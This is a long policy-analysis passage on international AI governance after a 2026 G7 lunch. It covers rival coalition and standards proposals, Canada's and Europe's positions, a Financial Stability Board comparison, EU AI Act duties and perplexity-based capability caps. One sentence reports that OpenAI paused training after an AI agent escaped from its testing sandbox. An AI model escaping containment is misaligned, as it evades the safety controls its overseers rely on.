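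Altman does not call for US leadership in the published excerpts of his speech, but Axios reported that Lehane said the same day that the US would lead the process, and Altman called the forum "US-led" two weeks later. Lehane's statement was consistent with the blueprint, which had described the United States as "particularly well positioned" to shape global governance. According to the OpenAI official, Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation.

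| Question | Altman's forum | Amodei and Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | The United States, according to Lehane in June and Altman in July | The United States |
| Who belongs? | Democratic countries, according to Lehane; in July, nations and companies that follow the rules | Democracies for Amodei; a US body working with democracies for Hassabis |
| What about China? | No exclusion in the published remarks | Amodei would exclude it from the chip trade; Hassabis would test its models |
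| What about chips? | Not part of the forum, though OpenAI wants tighter US export controls | Central to Amodei's plan; absent from Hassabis's |
| Who gets access? | Those who take part and follow the rules | Vetted users under shared conditions, in Amodei's plan |

The merged version is most misleading about China. Altman told the leaders that "everyone on Earth" should benefit from AI, and it would be odd to call standards "globally accepted" if they ignored one of the two main AI powers. But he also wanted the "free world" to make the rules, and Lehane spoke of a space for "the different democratic countries". These statements are compatible if democracies write the standards and other countries can adopt them later. The IAEA comparison suggests a wider forum, because that agency worked with both the United States and the Soviet Union during their arms race. Altman left the choice open,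 which made his forum easier to endorse than Amodei's coalition.

OpenAI was more specific about hardware in its blueprint, where it asked the US government to strengthen export controls, close loopholes and protect America's lead in computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore wanted much the same policy on chips, but Amodei made it a condition of international cooperation, while Altman left it out of his proposed forum.

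### From a forum to limits on AI

OpenAI's proposals expanded as its models improved. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September), Lehane (2026) called for mandatory safety rules in the United States and compatible international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop". He also said OpenAI would work on voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support". On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed linking national and international standards, common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents. The company still wanted the United States to lead, but that month Altman also argued for shared standards at the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat.

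In the same month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. The company later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A laboratory that pauses alone can fall behind its competitors, so it has an interest in a rule that would make them pause too.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such a rule on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted laboratories to agree to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, could exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's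 control over its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

In June Altman had urged the leaders at Évian to have their governments take responsibility. The November proposal was instead for a few laboratories to make a commitment to each other, although he and Brockman still thought society should decide how far AI may go. The change is understandable after five months without a forum.

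The proposed measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. The average of −log *p* over a large body of text is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Pachocki had suggested the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it was a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quoted a researcher at the evaluation group METR who preferred it to a limit on computing power, because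 laboratories keep learning to do more with the same amount of computing.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss figures and said he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures". He called loss an excellent research tool but said it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a company could keep to a limit on loss and still make its model more capable.

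Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that gap for models with public weights. Their scores on a broad index of ability rose about 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading laboratories, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubted that the result would hold for them, especially once a cap had given companies a strong reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

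As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss "and other measurements", not perplexity alone, and would not cross them until it could better understand and monitor its models. The two companies therefore disagreed more about what to measure than about whether to have limits.

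## Canada's support for US leadership

Mark Carney is the only head of government CNBC's sources named as accepting American leadership. Two people told CNBC he had agreed that the United States could lead the kind of coalition Amodei and Hassabis wanted. His office did not immediately respond. The Next Web reported this as "Canada said yes" in its headline, while Quartz wrote more cautiously that he had "signaled openness".

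According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said on the record that non-American leaders at the lunch had accepted that Washington "certainly could play the lead role" on AI standards. His remark is consistent with CNBC's account of Carney, but he was speaking of the leaders as a group.

### What Carney said in public

Carney held his press conference on 17 June before the lunch, so reporters could not ask him about it. He told them he had spoken to Trump informally seven or eight times in 36 hours and that AI was one of the subjects, according to paNOW's *Carney says he had several talks with Trump during G7* (2026). His office published its account of the summit, *Prime Minister Carney secures new partnerships* (2026), the same day. Its three sentences on the lunch say that the leaders discussed "a robust, coordinated approach" to the risks, and that Carney raised his national AI strategy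 and three Canadian objectives, including "building AI sovereignty", but they do not mention American leadership.

Carney's closest public remarks came on the weekend before the summit. On Saturday 13 June, answering questions at Trinity College Dublin, he called it "an imperative" to share defences, have common standards and hold back models with dangerous powers until others were ready for them, according to ANI's *Carney: G7 Summit Could Weave New World Order* (2026). He did not say who should set the standards. On Sunday he said that the United States would play a role in a new world order in which no single country had all the answers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Carney says no one country to characterize new world order* (2026).

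Carney reportedly agreed that the Americans "could lead", but nobody has described on what terms. This falls short of an endorsement, since there was no draft to endorse and he never backed the idea in public. He might have meant that Canada would follow American rules, or only that the Americans were capable of writing some. He also had reasons to be agreeable with Trump at the table. More than 70% of Canada's exports go to the United States, and the two countries' trade agreement with Mexico was up for renewal.

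### The Financial Stability Board

Lehane also told reporters that Carney had compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*. Nobody has reported that Carney applied the comparison to the coalition.

Carney had chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018, while he ran first the Bank of Canada and then the Bank of England. Earlier that week he had compared the shutdown of Anthropic's models to the 2008 financial crisis, saying "we have similar things in terms of model risk", according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. In banking, model risk is the danger of relying on a calculation that turns out to be wrong. If many banks use the same faulty calculation, they get into trouble together. Businesses that all depend on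 one AI model have a similar weakness, since a flaw in the model or a government order can stop them all on the same day.

The board grew out of a smaller body, the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 set up in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. The forum consisted mainly of rich countries. The 2008 crisis spread through banks that operated in many countries, while each regulator saw only part of their business. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a larger group of major economies, replaced the forum with the Financial Stability Board and gave seats to China, India, Brazil and others.

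The OECD's *AI in Finance Roundtable Agenda* describes the board as coordinating the work of national financial authorities. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the European Union, along with the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the bodies that write detailed rules for banks, insurers and securities markets. It has a small staff in Basel and decides by consensus. No country leads the board. An individual chairs it for a few years, and its chairs have included an Italian, a Canadian and an American.

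One of the Financial Stability Board's best-known standards, written while Carney was chair, was meant to spare taxpayers from rescuing the largest banks. G20 leaders asked for a proposal in 2013. The board published a draft in November 2014, collected comments from banks and others, and issued the final text a year later. By 2022, each of these banks' capital plus certain long-term debts had to equal at least 18% of its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments counted according to how risky they are. If a bank fails, regulators can write off those debts or turn them into shares, so the bank's investors take the loss.

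The board's charter creates no legal obligations, so each country had to write the 18% figure into its own rules to make it binding on banks. The US Federal Reserve did so in December 2016 and the European Union in 2019. Large Chinese banks got several more years to comply.

Members also agree to let other members check their work. Officials from several countries form a team, send the authorities a questionnaire and draft a report. The members discuss the draft, and the board publishes it with recommendations. A government that ignores the recommendations suffers some embarrassment and perhaps some distrust from investors. The Basel Committee, which writes the international capital rules for banks, does similar reviews. In 2014 it judged the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant" with its standard but could take no further action.

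A week before the leaders met at Évian, the Financial Stability Board published a draft of 12 "sound practices" for banks, insurers and other financial institutions that adopt AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), the draft begins with the duties of directors and senior managers. In *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in July that the final report would be a US contribution to the G20 later in the year. The practices cover only companies that use AI, not the laboratories that make it. In August the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, also asked authorities to support the "safe and responsible" release of models (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He made the request in a letter to finance ministers and central bankers, who do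 not normally make decisions about model releases.

### What would carry over to AI

Governments could start as the board did, without a treaty and with a group of seven that grew much wider within ten years. Carney seems to have had similar growth in mind for the G7 in general when he said in Dublin that it "no longer runs the world or pretends to", as CTV News' *Carney says G7 no longer runs the world or pretends to* reported. Reviews by other members would also suit AI. A team of British and Japanese testers could examine how the American government tests models and publish its criticisms, which would partly address the worry that Washington shows foreign governments only the findings it wants them to see. The board also publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and those banks face stricter requirements. A list of frontier models could work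 the same way.

Adoption through national regulators would be much harder. When the board was founded, its members already had bank supervisors with the legal power to inspect a bank, order it to raise capital or close it. Few countries have a regulator with comparable powers over AI laboratories, and those without one would have nobody to enforce a standard. Canada has an AI Safety Institute, which Carney promised to expand so that it could evaluate models, but that would not necessarily give it the power to stop a model's release.

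Banks are also more widely spread across the membership than frontier laboratories. Canada, France and Japan all have large banks that do business in each other's countries, so each government regulates its own banks, hosts foreign ones, and could be harmed if the others are lax. Most of the rules on frontier models would fall on companies in the United States, and the other members would mainly be customers. They could refuse to admit an American model that failed the standard, but in June they were asking for more access to American models.

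There is also no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, whereas bank regulators debating whether 18% is the right number can draw on audited accounts and a century of bank failures. The standard for large banks took more than eight years to go from the leaders' request to full effect, but Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when the US government intervened.

The board has no say over whether a government allows its companies to serve foreigners, so even a perfect copy of it would not have kept Fable 5 running in Toronto. Carney's comparison therefore fits common standards much better than it fits the problem he had spent the weekend talking about.

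### Building an alternative

Canada had already been preparing for that problem. On 4 June, eight days before Anthropic's models went offline, Carney presented a national strategy called AI for All. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes AI as a game "dominated by hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the companies with the largest cloud data centres. The government proposed "a coalition of aligned democracies" that would pool research, talent, computing power and public purchasing to offer "a credible alternative". It wanted computing infrastructure that a foreign government could not restrict or withdraw at will.

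Canada was already the coalition's first member. In February, Canada and Germany had launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance to use common AI models, share infrastructure and do joint research. They also planned shared standards and benchmarks for evaluating AI, similar to the work Hassabis wanted an American body to do. The Canadian government promised a public supercomputer, a C$500 million fund that could take stakes in AI companies, and more data centres under Canadian control. Its prospective partners had proposed 850 megawatts of data centre capacity by 2030.

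In *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*, Carney said Canada would build what it could, work with allies on the rest and buy from abroad only when both had failed. He warned that AI "could be weaponised against us", as payment systems and supply chains had been. He named no country, but AP's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026) noted that he had made a similar charge about economic integration in January, with the United States as the obvious example. The Star's *Wary of Americans, Canada bets on its own AI* (2026) described the United States as "notably absent" from the Canadian vision.

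In his Dublin lecture on 13 June, the day after the shutdown, Carney said sovereignty now "requires unhindered access to AI", along with critical minerals, payment systems and vaccines, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada. He told middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, that they could "compete for favour" or combine to create "a third path". For Canada, this meant separate coalitions for separate issues, and his example for AI was working with India and Australia.

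Carney spoke about Anthropic directly the next day. He said nobody was to blame so far, but countries would be at fault if they put up with the situation and did not "build out and diversify". *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) also quotes him saying that "it is never a good idea to have one option". Three days later, he reportedly agreed that Washington could lead.

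### Gomez and the second place

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, sat beside Carney at the lunch and proposed a goal that did not challenge American leadership. Newsday reported that he told the leaders the G7 should produce the second most capable AI as well as the first. China held second place. Gomez acknowledged that the United States was ahead, but said the next day that second place should also belong to a democracy, which was not yet the case.

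A strong second supplier among the democracies would have helped the Canadian companies that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June. They could have moved their work to a model that the Commerce Department had no authority over, even one weaker than Fable 5, as long as it was good enough for the work. Washington would have had to consider that before cutting them off.

Gomez has an obvious interest here. Cohere is Canada's leading model developer, and in the strategy the government calls it a world leader and promises to act as an "anchor customer" for Canadian firms. Washington would also still have some leverage over a Canadian model. The government acknowledges in the strategy that Canada relies on foreign factories for the chips that train such models, and American companies design most of the best chips, so the United States could withhold those too.

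### Whether the two policies fit together

Canada can arguably support US leadership on AI while also using suppliers from other countries. In Dublin, Carney asked for dangerous models to be kept back until others were ready. Most of those models come from American companies, so the US government is best able to keep them back, and anyone who wants that result has good reason to want Washington to take charge. This does not require Canada to buy all its AI from American firms. Canada can use American tests and German data centres, just as it can follow the same banking standards as the United States and still keep its own banks. Having other suppliers would also make American leadership safer to accept, because a country that can go elsewhere can object when the leader behaves badly. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, expressed the general idea as "sovereignty is not solitude", a phrase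 Koetsier used in the title of *Canada Declares Digital Independence, But ‘Sovereignty Is Not Solitude’*.

The opposite case is that a US-led coalition would control what Canada most feared losing, since Amodei's version covered access to frontier models and trade in chips. If Washington led on those, Canada would be giving more authority to the government whose power over AI it was trying to escape, in the hope of better access, which looks a lot like competing for favour. The coalition's standards could also clash directly with those that Canada's alliance with Germany was meant to produce. Canada would then have to choose which tests its companies should pass, and the American ones would come with the better models. *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls the alliance with Germany the strategy's most promising geopolitical idea but criticizes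 the government for glossing over how competition between great powers could deepen the dependence it wanted to reduce.

The first argument is stronger if "lead" meant leading the work on standards, as Lehane described it and as the comparison with the Financial Stability Board suggests, while the second is stronger if it meant deciding who gets the models. Canada could accept American leadership over access to the models without contradicting itself only if Washington made a concession in return, such as promising notice before a shutdown or giving allies a right to appeal, and nobody has reported that Carney asked for either. But he kept looking for other partners. Solomon went on to work on an AI safety organisation, and in November Carney and Xi Jinping agreed to strengthen cooperation on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*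 (2026).

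## The European response

Like Carney, European leaders wanted both access to American models and less dependence on them. The day before the lunch, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" by the order against Anthropic. He thought the order began an era in which Washington would use its AI as a weapon against allies. But the Europeans had decided not to confront Trump over the order, according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*, and Brussels hoped for a "circle of trust" with Washington.

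### Macron's platform of democracies

Macron presented his own plan to reporters after the lunch, in remarks published in English as *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026). He wanted "a platform for discussion and cooperation between a number of democracies" whose members would "jointly establish common standards" and share what they learned about cybersecurity threats. Ministers were to finish the details in September.

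Macron's proposal overlaps a good deal with what Amodei wanted. Both men wanted to limit membership to democracies, at least at first, and to keep frontier models away from authoritarian governments. But Macron did not say the United States should lead, and his word "jointly" suggests he expected the members to write the standards together. He described the platform as a further step after the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which France and Canada started and the OECD hosts.

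Macron said the leaders had more or less agreed on "exactly this", but they signed very little. He listed nine unanimous statements from the summit, none of them mainly about AI, and DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reports that there was no joint declaration on access. However, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a passage in which the leaders agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" in assessing AI models. The passage does not specify who would write those standards.

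Macron was blunter about the shutdown than his colleagues. He called it "a good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models but "a bad thing" that their reaction was "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI on last day* (2026). He also appealed to American self-interest. Stargardter reports him saying that nobody would buy US AI if they feared it could stop working at any moment.

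Suppose a French insurer wants to rebuild its claims department around an American model. If the US government can turn the model off at short notice, the insurer must either keep a second system ready, which makes the American model more expensive to use, or choose a weaker supplier from the start, in which case the American company loses the sale. If enough customers faced this choice, American laboratories would have less money to train their next models, and the US government would have weakened the industry it was trying to protect.

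"Nobody" was an exaggeration. A bank looking for flaws in its software gains little from a dependable model that cannot find them. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, the obvious European alternative, admitted that week that his company did "not yet own the best language models". Macron's argument still holds if only some customers hedge, and his own government was hedging. France had promised every civil servant an assistant running on Mistral's models, The Next Web reported. Macron also said France would put more money into its AI industry in case international cooperation broke down, according to Newsday.

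Macron also pursued access through diplomacy. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he had discussed options with Amodei, while the leaders considered the trusted partners scheme. He wanted the countries' security agencies to start working together before anyone had agreed on standards.

### Von der Leyen and the sovereignty package

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, avoided criticising Washington and praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. "The US and EU need to be strong partners in AI," she told the lunch, according to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* (2026). She argued that the two sides already used each other's technology and had interconnected financial systems, so both would benefit from Europeans using the best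 models safely. An attack that brings down a large European bank could cost American banks money within hours, so the US Treasury has a reason to want European defenders well equipped.

POLITICO reported that she also spoke of "shared security interests and a common responsibility to lead". This politely suggested that the EU and the United States lead together, instead of a US-led coalition. According to To Manifesto, a Greek news site, she added that the EU and the United States together account for 70% of the global market, a reminder that Europe could offer customers even though it had few frontier models.

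Von der Leyen made her most specific proposal two days before the lunch, in *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa* (2026). She compared AI models to aircraft and medical devices, which regulators expect manufacturers to test before anyone uses them. She wanted G7 countries to exchange information and the "independent entities" that evaluate models to cooperate before a release. The plural "entities" leaves room for a European evaluator with equal standing, whereas Hassabis wanted a single American body.

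The Commission had an immediate reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Before the shutdown, it had been negotiating access to Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and its officials were due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco the day after the lunch.

The Commission was also trying to make Europe less dependent. In early June, before the shutdown, it had presented a technology sovereignty package, with proposed laws to strengthen the European cloud, AI and semiconductor industries. It had also announced plans for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. Von der Leyen said at Évian that Europe wanted its own AI future but "not in isolation". After the shutdown, the Commission called the affair "a further illustration" of the need for technological sovereignty.

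More European computing power would help only in some cases. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that an American model running in a French data centre could still be switched off from the United States. The council, which advises the French government, thought the package did more for supply than for demand. It wanted public bodies to favour European suppliers and wanted large European companies to buy more from them, because a European laboratory without customers gains little from a new computing centre.

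### Germany, Italy, Britain, Japan and India

Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said he hoped for "intensive co-ordination with the American government" because all countries should be able to use the new technology, The National reported. He added that Europe had to catch up. He did not say whether coordination meant accepting American standards.

Giorgia Meloni told reporters at the end of the summit that Ukraine and the Middle East had dominated the talks. Uljan Sharka, the Italian executive who runs the AI company Domyn, did not blame Trump for the order. He thought Anthropic had forced the government to act by advertising how good its models were at finding software flaws. Keir Starmer's main digital announcement that week was a ban on social media for children under 16. The clearest British support for common AI standards came from Victor Riparbelli, an executive at Synthesia.

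Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, called AI an engine of growth and stressed the need for a "trustworthy" framework to deal with the risks, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, when the group produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Her reported remarks neither endorse American leadership nor conflict with it.

Narendra Modi said at the lunch that no country could be secure in cyberspace unless all were, according to the text published by PMINDIA, the Indian prime minister's website. He therefore wanted democracies to have access to frontier models so that they could protect their critical systems. He also proposed common standards and testing frameworks, and gave civil aviation and shipping as examples of successful global rules. Nearly every country, including China, belongs to the United Nations agencies for those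 industries. Although Modi's argument for access was about democracies, his examples of rule-making involved many more countries than anything Amodei proposed. He also wanted the benefits to reach the poorer countries of the Global South, few of which would have belonged to a group of wealthy democracies.

### Mensch's objection

Mensch made the sharpest criticism of American leadership, and it concerned standards, the part of the proposal that most people liked. He told POLITICO after the lunch that the way to become "unassailable in countries other than the United States" was "owning the standards and enforcing them". He said American companies tended to argue that "we'll set standards here, and then we'll export them to you".

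Economists call the underlying idea "raising rivals' costs". A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. If a standard required every maker of a frontier model to spend $50 million a year on testing, security and paperwork, that would be 0.25% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for a European competitor with $500 million. The European company would have to raise its prices or cut the budget for its next model.

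A standard can also favour one way of doing business. People who write standards usually start from what they know, and the leading American laboratories run their best models on computers they control. A standard might require developers to monitor requests for signs of hacking, keep records and cut off users who break the rules. Anthropic already did this with Fable 5. Mistral, however, sells models with public weights that customers can run on their own machines, where Mistral cannot see the requests or cut anyone off. Mistral would fail such a standard with these models even if it tested them as carefully as Anthropic does its own.

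Mistral could not easily fix this, because the lack of control is its selling point. If no government can switch off a customer's model, Mistral cannot either, even if the customer turns out to be a criminal. To meet a standard based on its American competitors' products, Mistral would have to give up what distinguishes it from them.

An American standard would matter little in Germany until someone there required it. A German hospital might ask for the certificate when it buys software, or an insurer might refuse to cover a bank without it. Mistral would then need American approval to sell to such a customer. Under a plan like Hassabis's, it might have to hand over an unreleased model for up to 30 days to a body funded largely by its competitors. If those competitors had helped to write the tests, they would also learn of changes sooner. After a few years, the standard would be more or less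 "unassailable", because so many contracts and regulations would refer to it that replacing it would be expensive, even if Europeans had a better one.

Europe has benefited from the same process. European governments adopted a common mobile phone standard, GSM, in the late 1980s. Nokia and Ericsson, which helped develop it, then sold GSM equipment all over the world. GSM was a good standard, and customers gained from phones that worked across borders, but it also gave its developers an advantage.

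Mensch had no draft to criticise, so he argued from a general pattern. The French AI and Digital Council sees a similar pattern in AI. It describes the struggle to impose standards as an old and often hidden form of power in the digital economy. It argues that large American companies use claims of danger, which it thinks lack scientific consensus, to justify control over the technology and stifle competition. But a requirement can help American companies and also be justified. Nobody can withdraw a model that can write attacks on hospital software once its weights are public. Whether a rule against publishing such weights is fair depends on how dangerous a model must be before the rule applies. A threshold that covered only models like Mythos would be much easier to defend than one that covered every capable model with public weights.

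Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier might have spared Mistral at first, but only until its models reached the frontier. Mensch wanted Europe to catch up. In May he had told French lawmakers that Europe had two years to avoid becoming a customer of American and Chinese suppliers, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*.

Mensch had plenty to gain from distrust of American AI. Mistral was reportedly negotiating to raise about €3 billion at nearly double its previous valuation, and the shutdown had just made its sales pitch more persuasive. Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch* reports that he also wants European governments to favour European companies when they buy technology. That would raise costs for American rivals. But he had made his argument well before the summit. In a 2024 newspaper profile, *Europe's A.I.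 Champion Sets Sights on Tech Giants in U.S*, he said that without a European champion "the road map gets set by the United States".

### Riparbelli's case for standards

Riparbelli also told POLITICO after the lunch that standards would probably have the "highest impact" of the ideas discussed and were "the most realistic to agree on". He did not explain why, but the alternatives were harder to agree on. A common embargo on chips for China would close a large market to some countries' manufacturers. A guarantee of access would require Washington to give up a power it had used five days earlier. Governments can begin work on a testing standard by sending engineers to a meeting, and each can decide later whether to make the result compulsory.

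Riparbelli probably found this easier to say because his company, Synthesia, does not compete with Anthropic or OpenAI to build the most capable general model. It makes software that produces videos with artificial presenters. A frontier standard would place little burden on it and could make the models it buys more reliable. Riparbelli also wanted the G7 and its allies to "band together" to win the AI race, and saw this as a reason to agree on something soon.

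He and Mensch can both be right. If standards are the most likely result, who controls them matters more than who controls a coalition that may never exist. Macron's platform would meet part of Mensch's objection by letting Europeans help write the standards. The members could meet more of it by letting approved testers in any of their countries issue the certificate, and by specifying how much misuse a developer must prevent without prescribing the method. A model with public weights might still fail because it was too dangerous, but not because its developer had no log of conversations.

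### The duties in the EU AI Act

Europe could already require companies to test their models without waiting for a new standard. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed that level in 2023, so by 2026 the threshold covered models well behind the best.

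A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by having people attack it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these requirements. Developers who follow it send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused.

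These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, so they covered Fable 5 from the day of its release. But the Act did not allow the Commission to enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than six weeks after the lunch. From that date, the Commission could demand documents, examine a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It could also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

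The Act is therefore binding, unlike the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's plan, but developers do not need the Commission's permission before releasing a model. Amodei's plan and the later stage of Hassabis's both went further than European law on this point.

### Where an American standard would fit

Much of the testing could serve both the US and the EU. The code of practice names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. Amodei's list of four also includes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A laboratory could run one set of hacking tests, give the results to an American body and include them in its report to Brussels. The Act requires evaluation methods to reflect the state of the art, but does not require them to come from Europe.

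Outside standards also have a legal route into Europe. A company that follows a "harmonised" European standard, written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's official journal, is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. European standards organisations often adopt texts from international bodies such as the ISO. An American test could enter European law this way, after a vote by European experts. This would be slow, but it would answer Mensch better than simply accepting the American certificate. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued in November, committed its supporters to a common evaluation framework "building on existing frameworks", which at least leaves room for the Act.

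The two systems would conflict if Washington expected its certificate to replace European checks. The Commission has to enforce the Act itself and could not accept an American certificate as proof that a company had met all its duties. The American tests might not cover manipulation, for example. The thresholds would also differ, because Hassabis would select models by benchmark scores, while the EU presumes risk from the computing power used in training. One of Mistral's models could therefore be exempt in America but subject to the strictest duties in the EU.

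The secrecy of Hassabis's tests could also create a legal conflict for American laboratories. The Commission can ask a developer to document how it evaluated a model. If the most important results were classified, a laboratory might have to choose between withholding them from the Commission and breaking American law.

An export order like the one of 12 June would make this worse, because the AI Office's staff are foreign persons. If the US government restricted a model this way while it was still on sale in Europe, the Commission could demand access to examine it, and the company would need the Commerce Department's permission to comply.

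## Whether Washington could lead

Amodei and Hassabis reportedly wanted the United States to lead, and Altman soon did too. Macron wanted joint standards, and Mensch objected to American ones. Nobody disputed that American companies had the best models, but they disagreed about how far other countries could depend on the US government. The government's conduct between June and October is better evidence on that question than anything people said at the lunch.

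### The cases for and against

The three leading Western laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all belong to American companies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as frontier developers, and the only foreign companies it names are Chinese. A coalition of democracies without the United States would therefore be writing rules for models made mostly outside its member countries.

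Washington also has powers over these companies that its allies lack. The EU can order a model off the European market, but it cannot stop the company from releasing it in the United States, where a criminal could use it to attack a bank in Milan. The US government can block that release, and its agencies had been testing Anthropic's models before release for nearly two years. Even Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), which is very critical of the administration, calls global rules a "non-starter without the US and its powerful AI companies".

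Washington's order of 12 June took two American models off the market worldwide in one evening, which no other G7 government could have done. To anyone who worries mainly about dangerous models, that power is a reason to put Washington in charge.

The order is also the main reason to doubt that Washington could lead. It came without notice, five days before the lunch, and applied to people in allied countries who were using the models to defend their own systems. According to Chatham House, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. The think tank argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis that crosses borders, such as an AI-enabled financial crash, because it weakens the shared evidence and trust governments would need to respond.

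The order also reversed a ten-day-old policy. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that within a month Trump delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting, signed a slimmer one that ruled out mandatory licensing, and then imposed controls that critics called licensing under another name.

### What the administration said

Trump called the lunch "excellent" at his press conference. He said people had to be careful with AI, "but we're leading China. We're leading the world on that," Axios reported. By leading he meant being ahead, which doesn't require organising other countries, and his reported remarks mention neither a coalition nor standards. It was Lehane, who works for OpenAI, who said the United States would lead a standards process.

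The day before, a White House official said in a statement to Reuters that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and would keep addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model. The statement, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, did not offer allies access.

Later statements were also mostly about staying ahead. Lutnick wrote on 30 June that his department's work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, praised "this foundation of America First", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Trump told an interviewer that "we are leading everybody by a lot" and that the Europeans were "losing their way entrepreneurially". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which quotes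 the interview, concludes that the White House now judged allies by how much they could help the United States win the AI race. Coverage of the lunch quotes neither Rubio nor Bessent on the coalition.

The United States could still lead in the way Amodei wanted, since an administration can take the lead on standards without announcing it at a summit. But Chatham House says the administration prefers deals with one country at a time, often with AI companies as parties, such as those for data centre projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. A coalition whose members wrote rules together would have departed from that practice.

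### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), two weeks before the lunch. It set out his administration's first general procedure for dealing with models like Mythos and gave officials 60 days to work out the details.

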